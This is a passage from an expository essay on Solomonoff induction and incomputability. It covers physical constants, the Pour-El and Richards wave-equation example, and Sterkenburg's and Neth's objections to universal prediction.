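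Prediction requires only finitely many digits of these constants, because observations have finite accuracy. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, gives a figure of about ½ log₂ n bits per constant for n observations, the same as for the coin with an incomputable bias. For a trillion observations, that is about 20 bits per constant, or 400 bits for 20 constants. *Epistemology as Information Theory* puts the limit of physical measurement at 15 or 20 digits. Even at 20 digits each, 20 constants take only about 1,300 bits.

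Starting conditions can cause more trouble, because even a very simple law can produce uncomputable observations if the starting state is uncomputable. Suppose a system's state is a number between 0 and 1. In each round, we observe a 0 if the state is below 1/2 and a 1 otherwise, and then the state doubles and loses its whole-number part. The observations are the binary digits of the starting state, so if that state is Ω, M predicts them no better than a fair coin would. Geroch and Hartle's argument doesn't cover this case, because they exclude numbers that depend on how things happened to start, such as the ratio of the Earth's mass to the Moon's.

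If the starting state is instead drawn uniformly at random, the observations are fair coin tosses, which come from a computable measure. The first defence therefore needs only a computable probability distribution over starting states, not computable starting states. The same is true of randomness that enters later. *Zeno machines and hypercomputation* reports a result by Willem Fouché about the Wiener process, the standard model of a randomly jittering particle. With probability one, the particle's position is incomputable at every computable time after the start, but a simple formula gives the probability of finding it in any given region.

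Hutter also considers a universe with continuous space and time. We could list all the points with rational coordinates and write a 1 for each point that a particle occupies and a 0 for each empty one. The resulting infinite string would describe the whole continuous universe, but it need not be computable, since some infinite strings, such as the digits of Ω, are not.

### A wave with an incomputable value

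In 1981, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards published an example in which both the law and the starting conditions are computable but the result isn't. It uses the wave equation, which describes ideal waves such as sound in a uniform medium. *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability* (2022) gives a version in which the starting shape is computable and has continuous slopes, but the wave's value at the origin at time 2π is incomputable.

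This can't happen in one dimension. If a one-dimensional wave starts at rest, its value at any point at time t is the average of the starting values a distance t to the left and right. *Complexity Theory for Integrable Functions* (2026) gives the general formula. In three dimensions, the wave arrives from every direction, and its value also depends on the slopes of the starting shape. A program that can calculate a shape to any accuracy can't always calculate its slope, because a tiny ripple can be steep.

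We can use this to build an example. A program searches for programs that halt, and a(i) is the number of the i-th one it finds. For each i, we add a spherical ripple around the origin, with height 2^(−i−a(i)). At distance 1 from the origin, the ripple passes through zero with slope 2^(−a(i)). To calculate the starting shape to within 2⁻ᵏ, a program needs only the first k ripples, because the heights of all the later ones add up to less than that. At time 1, however, the value at the origin is the sum of the slopes:

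2^(−a(1)) + 2^(−a(2)) + 2^(−a(3)) + …

Binary digit j of this number is 1 if program j halts and 0 if it doesn't, so no program can calculate the number. *On Measurement and Computation* (2011) describes Pour-El's construction as based on a sum of the same form. It also reports a stronger 1997 result, in which the solution isn't computable near any point of a chosen region of space and time.

*Algorithmic Information Theoretic Issues in Quantum Mechanics* traces the problem to the slopes of the wave's starting shape. Under some technical conditions, a linear operation on functions preserves computability exactly when there is a limit to how much it can magnify small changes. The operation that turns the starting shape of a three-dimensional wave into its later shape has no such limit if we measure a change only by its height. A common bound on the derivatives of the starting shape limits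 how sharp its ripples can be. *Computing Solution Operators of Boundary-value Problems for Some Linear Hyperbolic Systems* (2013) proves that, with such a bound, the solutions of many wave problems are computable.

Kieu's *An anatomy of a quantum adiabatic algorithm that transcends the Turing computability* lists two conditions for using such a wave to calculate something incomputable. The physical wave must obey the equation exactly, and we must be able to measure it with infinite precision. The first condition fails for sound. If the wavelength halves with each ripple and distances are in metres, the 40th ripple is about 6 trillionths of a metre long, smaller than an atom.

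Even if both conditions held, this particular wave wouldn't be a problem for M. Its successive digits are the list of halting programs, which M predicts very well. But if we replaced a(i) with the length of the i-th halting program, the value at the origin would be Ω, and M would do no better than chance on its digits.

### A theory that no algorithm can apply

Geroch and Hartle consider quantum gravity a more serious candidate for incomputable physics. One approach averages over all possible four-dimensional shapes of space and time, approximating each one by joining simple blocks together. To count each shape once, a program would have to determine whether two arrangements of blocks have the same topology, but no program can do this for every pair of four-dimensional arrangements.

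This doesn't prove that the theory's predictions are incomputable, because there may be another way to calculate them. Geroch and Hartle illustrate this with the sum of 3⁻ⁿ/L(n) over all programs n that halt, where L(n) is the number of steps program n takes. No program can find every L(n). But a program still running after 1,000 steps contributes less than a thousandth of 3⁻ⁿ, whether or not it ever halts, so the sum is computable. The final theory might also count duplicate shapes, which would remove the difficulty.

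They would regard an incomputable theory as an inconvenience for physics but "far from a disaster". The theory would still make definite predictions, but calculating one to within 10%, then 1%, then 0.1% might require a new idea at each step. A program in M's class could contain any finite number of these results, but no single program could produce them all.

### What finite data can settle

No finite set of observations can refute the assumption that the world is computable, because some program prints those observations and then 0s forever. Observations can't prove it either, since any finite string could continue with the digits of Ω. Geroch and Hartle similarly argue that experiments alone can't establish that a number is measurable, because this would take infinitely many repetitions with ever smaller errors.

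Data could still change the mind of someone who considers both possibilities. Suppose this person gives a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰ to the hypothesis that one of Dai's black boxes solves the halting problem, and nearly all the remaining weight to M. If the box is genuine, the hypothesis predicts every answer with certainty, while M's log-loss grows without limit, so the hypothesis eventually gets most of the weight. But this takes a very long time, because going from a million answers to a billion adds only about 10 bits to the upper bound on M's log-loss. The person also can't check all the answers without solving the halting problem.

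M itself can't reach this conclusion, because it gives the incomputable hypothesis no weight. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* argues that a larger hypothesis class wouldn't fix this defect. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently strong formal language can't define truth for its own statements. If we write the hypotheses in such a language, none of them can describe a device that decides which of the language's statements are true. If an alien claimed to have such a device, the claim would get probability zero, although most people would give it at least a small chance.

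### Whether only the predictor has to be computable

The second defence avoids these questions by making no assumption about how the data arise. Sterkenburg compares it to an argument by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who accepted that nobody could show in advance that induction will work. Reichenbach hoped to show instead that induction succeeds whenever any method does.

For M, "any method" means any computable predictor. On every sequence, M's log-loss exceeds that of each computable predictor by at most a fixed number of bits, so if M predicts a world badly, every computable predictor does too. This guarantee is weaker than what Reichenbach wanted, because it limits only the total loss. Sterkenburg notes that for any two versions of M there are sequences on which their forecasts never come to agree.

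The second defence still makes the physical assumption that our own methods are computable. If halting boxes existed, a forecaster could use one to predict the digits of Ω perfectly, which M can't do. M could use the box's answers only if they were in its data.

Sterkenburg's main objection is that if we may use only computable predictors, then by Putnam's argument we can't use M, and no computable predictor can take its place. The theorem compares computable predictors with M, and it gives no reason to use any of the computable ones.

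We could try to permit more methods, until M is one of them.

| Permitted predictors | Is one of them nearly as good as every other? |
|---|---|
| Those with computable forecasts | No |
| Those with lower semicomputable forecasts | No |
| Those with limit-computable forecasts | No |
| Those derived from lower semicomputable semimeasures | Yes, M |

M's forecasts aren't lower semicomputable, so the second row doesn't include M. The third row includes M, but also predictors that M can't match. Sterkenburg adds that the same problem occurs at every higher level of computability. Only the last row succeeds, and Sterkenburg doubts that it is a natural description of the methods available to anyone.

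Defenders could reply that M is the best compromise between being usable and being universal. Sterkenburg answers that we could equally say M fails on both counts, since it isn't computable and the class it covers isn't the one we wanted. He concludes that there is no universal prediction method.

This is a convincing reply to the claim that M is the best method of prediction. But the inequality still holds, and it implies the narrower claim that human forecasters with computable reasoning can't do far better than M, even in an incomputable world.

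### Approximations that never agree

In practice, people would have to use a computable approximation of M, for example by running each program for a limited time. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that relying on an approximation undermines the usual answer to another objection, that M depends on the choice of universal machine.

On a machine with a very short program for "ten 0s, then 1s forever", M may predict a 1 after ten 0s, even though we would expect it to predict another 0. The usual answer is that such differences disappear as data accumulate. Any two versions of M dominate each other, so their forecasts converge with probability one.

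Computable approximations have no such guarantee. By Putnam's argument, each one has a computable sequence that it never learns, and another approximation may learn that sequence. In a simple case, predictor A treats every bit as a fair coin toss, while predictor B gives weight 1/2 to the fair coin and 1/2 to endless 0s. After twenty 0s, A gives another 0 a probability of 1/2, and B gives it more than 0.999999. As the 0s continue, B's probability that every future bit will be 0 approaches 1, while A's remains zero.

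Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart about such cases. If one predictor gives positive probability to something the other rules out, the first must also give positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as both are updated on the same data. In the example, B gives this a probability of 1/2. A serious approximation of M would include endless 0s, but there would still be some more complex sequence it could never learn.

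The two answers, approximation and convergence, don't work together. M is incomputable, so we have to use approximations, but we can rely on convergence to make the choice of machine harmless only if we use M itself.

We could make the approximations converge by accepting only those that rule out exactly the same things. But they would then all rule out certain computable sequences. Neth points out that this assumes more about the world than that it is computable, which Solomonoff's theory was meant to avoid.

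Another response is to treat M as one's real beliefs and the approximations as tools for reporting them. Neth doubts that a physical agent can hold an incomputable prior. Even if it could, its reported forecasts would come from the approximations, which would still fail on some computable sequence.

Rathmanner and Hutter suggest reducing the dependence on the machine by placing earlier knowledge, perhaps all of science, before the data. Different versions of M would then mostly agree by the time the new predictions began. This helps M, but it isn't guaranteed to help two approximations that may never converge.

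Neth's argument shows that approximations can disagree forever, but not that they will do so on ordinary data. In Putnam's construction, the source of the data has to carry out the predictor's calculation before producing each bit. An opponent in a game or a market might do this, but a natural process like the weather presumably doesn't.

### M as a gold standard

Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that algorithmic probability could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard'" for induction systems even though it is incomputable. Rathmanner and Hutter compare it to perfect play in chess, which a search through every possible game would find. No computer can complete that search, but Deep Blue approximated it well enough to beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chemists likewise approximate quantum electrodynamics because the exact calculations are usually too hard. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that an incomputable ideal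 may differ little in practice from one that merely takes too long to compute.

We can solve simple chess endings completely and check how well a program plays them, but we can only partly check a predictor against M. Suppose a predictor's log-loss on some data is 1,000 bits, and we find an 800-bit program that prints the data. M's log-loss is then at most 800 bits, so the predictor is at least 200 bits worse than M. But we can't generally show that a predictor is close to M, because some short program that is still running may eventually print the data.

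Incomputable ideals have nonetheless led to useful methods. Rathmanner and Hutter describe a measure of how different two objects x and y are, based on K(x|y), the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y:

difference = max(K(x|y), K(y|x)) ÷ max(K(x), K(y))

If two files each have a Kolmogorov complexity (K) of 1,000 bits, but only 200 bits when the other file is given, the difference between them is 200/1,000, or 0.2. K is incomputable, so researchers use the length of a file after ordinary compression instead. They have used this method to reconstruct the evolutionary tree of 24 mammals from DNA and to group more than 50 languages by their common roots.

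Another example is context tree weighting, which predicts each bit from the few bits before it. It mixes all prediction rules of a certain type, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. The number of rules grows extremely fast with the number of earlier bits they may use, but the method calculates the whole mixture efficiently. Rathmanner and Hutter regard it as a practical approximation of M. However, its inventors designed it for data compression, so its success is weaker evidence that M is a good guide for designing predictors.

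Sterkenburg objects that the advice to approximate M doesn't rule out any computable predictor. For any such predictor, we can design a universal machine that, within some time limit, imitates only that predictor, so the predictor counts as an approximation of M on that machine. To get useful advice, we would have to argue for a particular machine and a particular way of approximating M. Sterkenburg thinks these arguments would look much like arguments for particular assumptions about the data. Without arguments for a machine and a way of approximating M, the advice is little more than to consider as many hypotheses as possible.

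Proponents would add that simpler hypotheses should get more weight. Sterkenburg replies that every predictor favours data that are simple in some description language, so this advice is also empty until we specify the language.

These objections apply to M as a target for designers, but M is more useful as a limit on what they can achieve. For a fixed universal machine, a predictor with a 10,000-bit program can beat M by at most about 10,000 bits of total log-loss, ignoring a constant, whether or not the world is computable. Over a billion predictions, that averages at most about 0.00001 bits per prediction.
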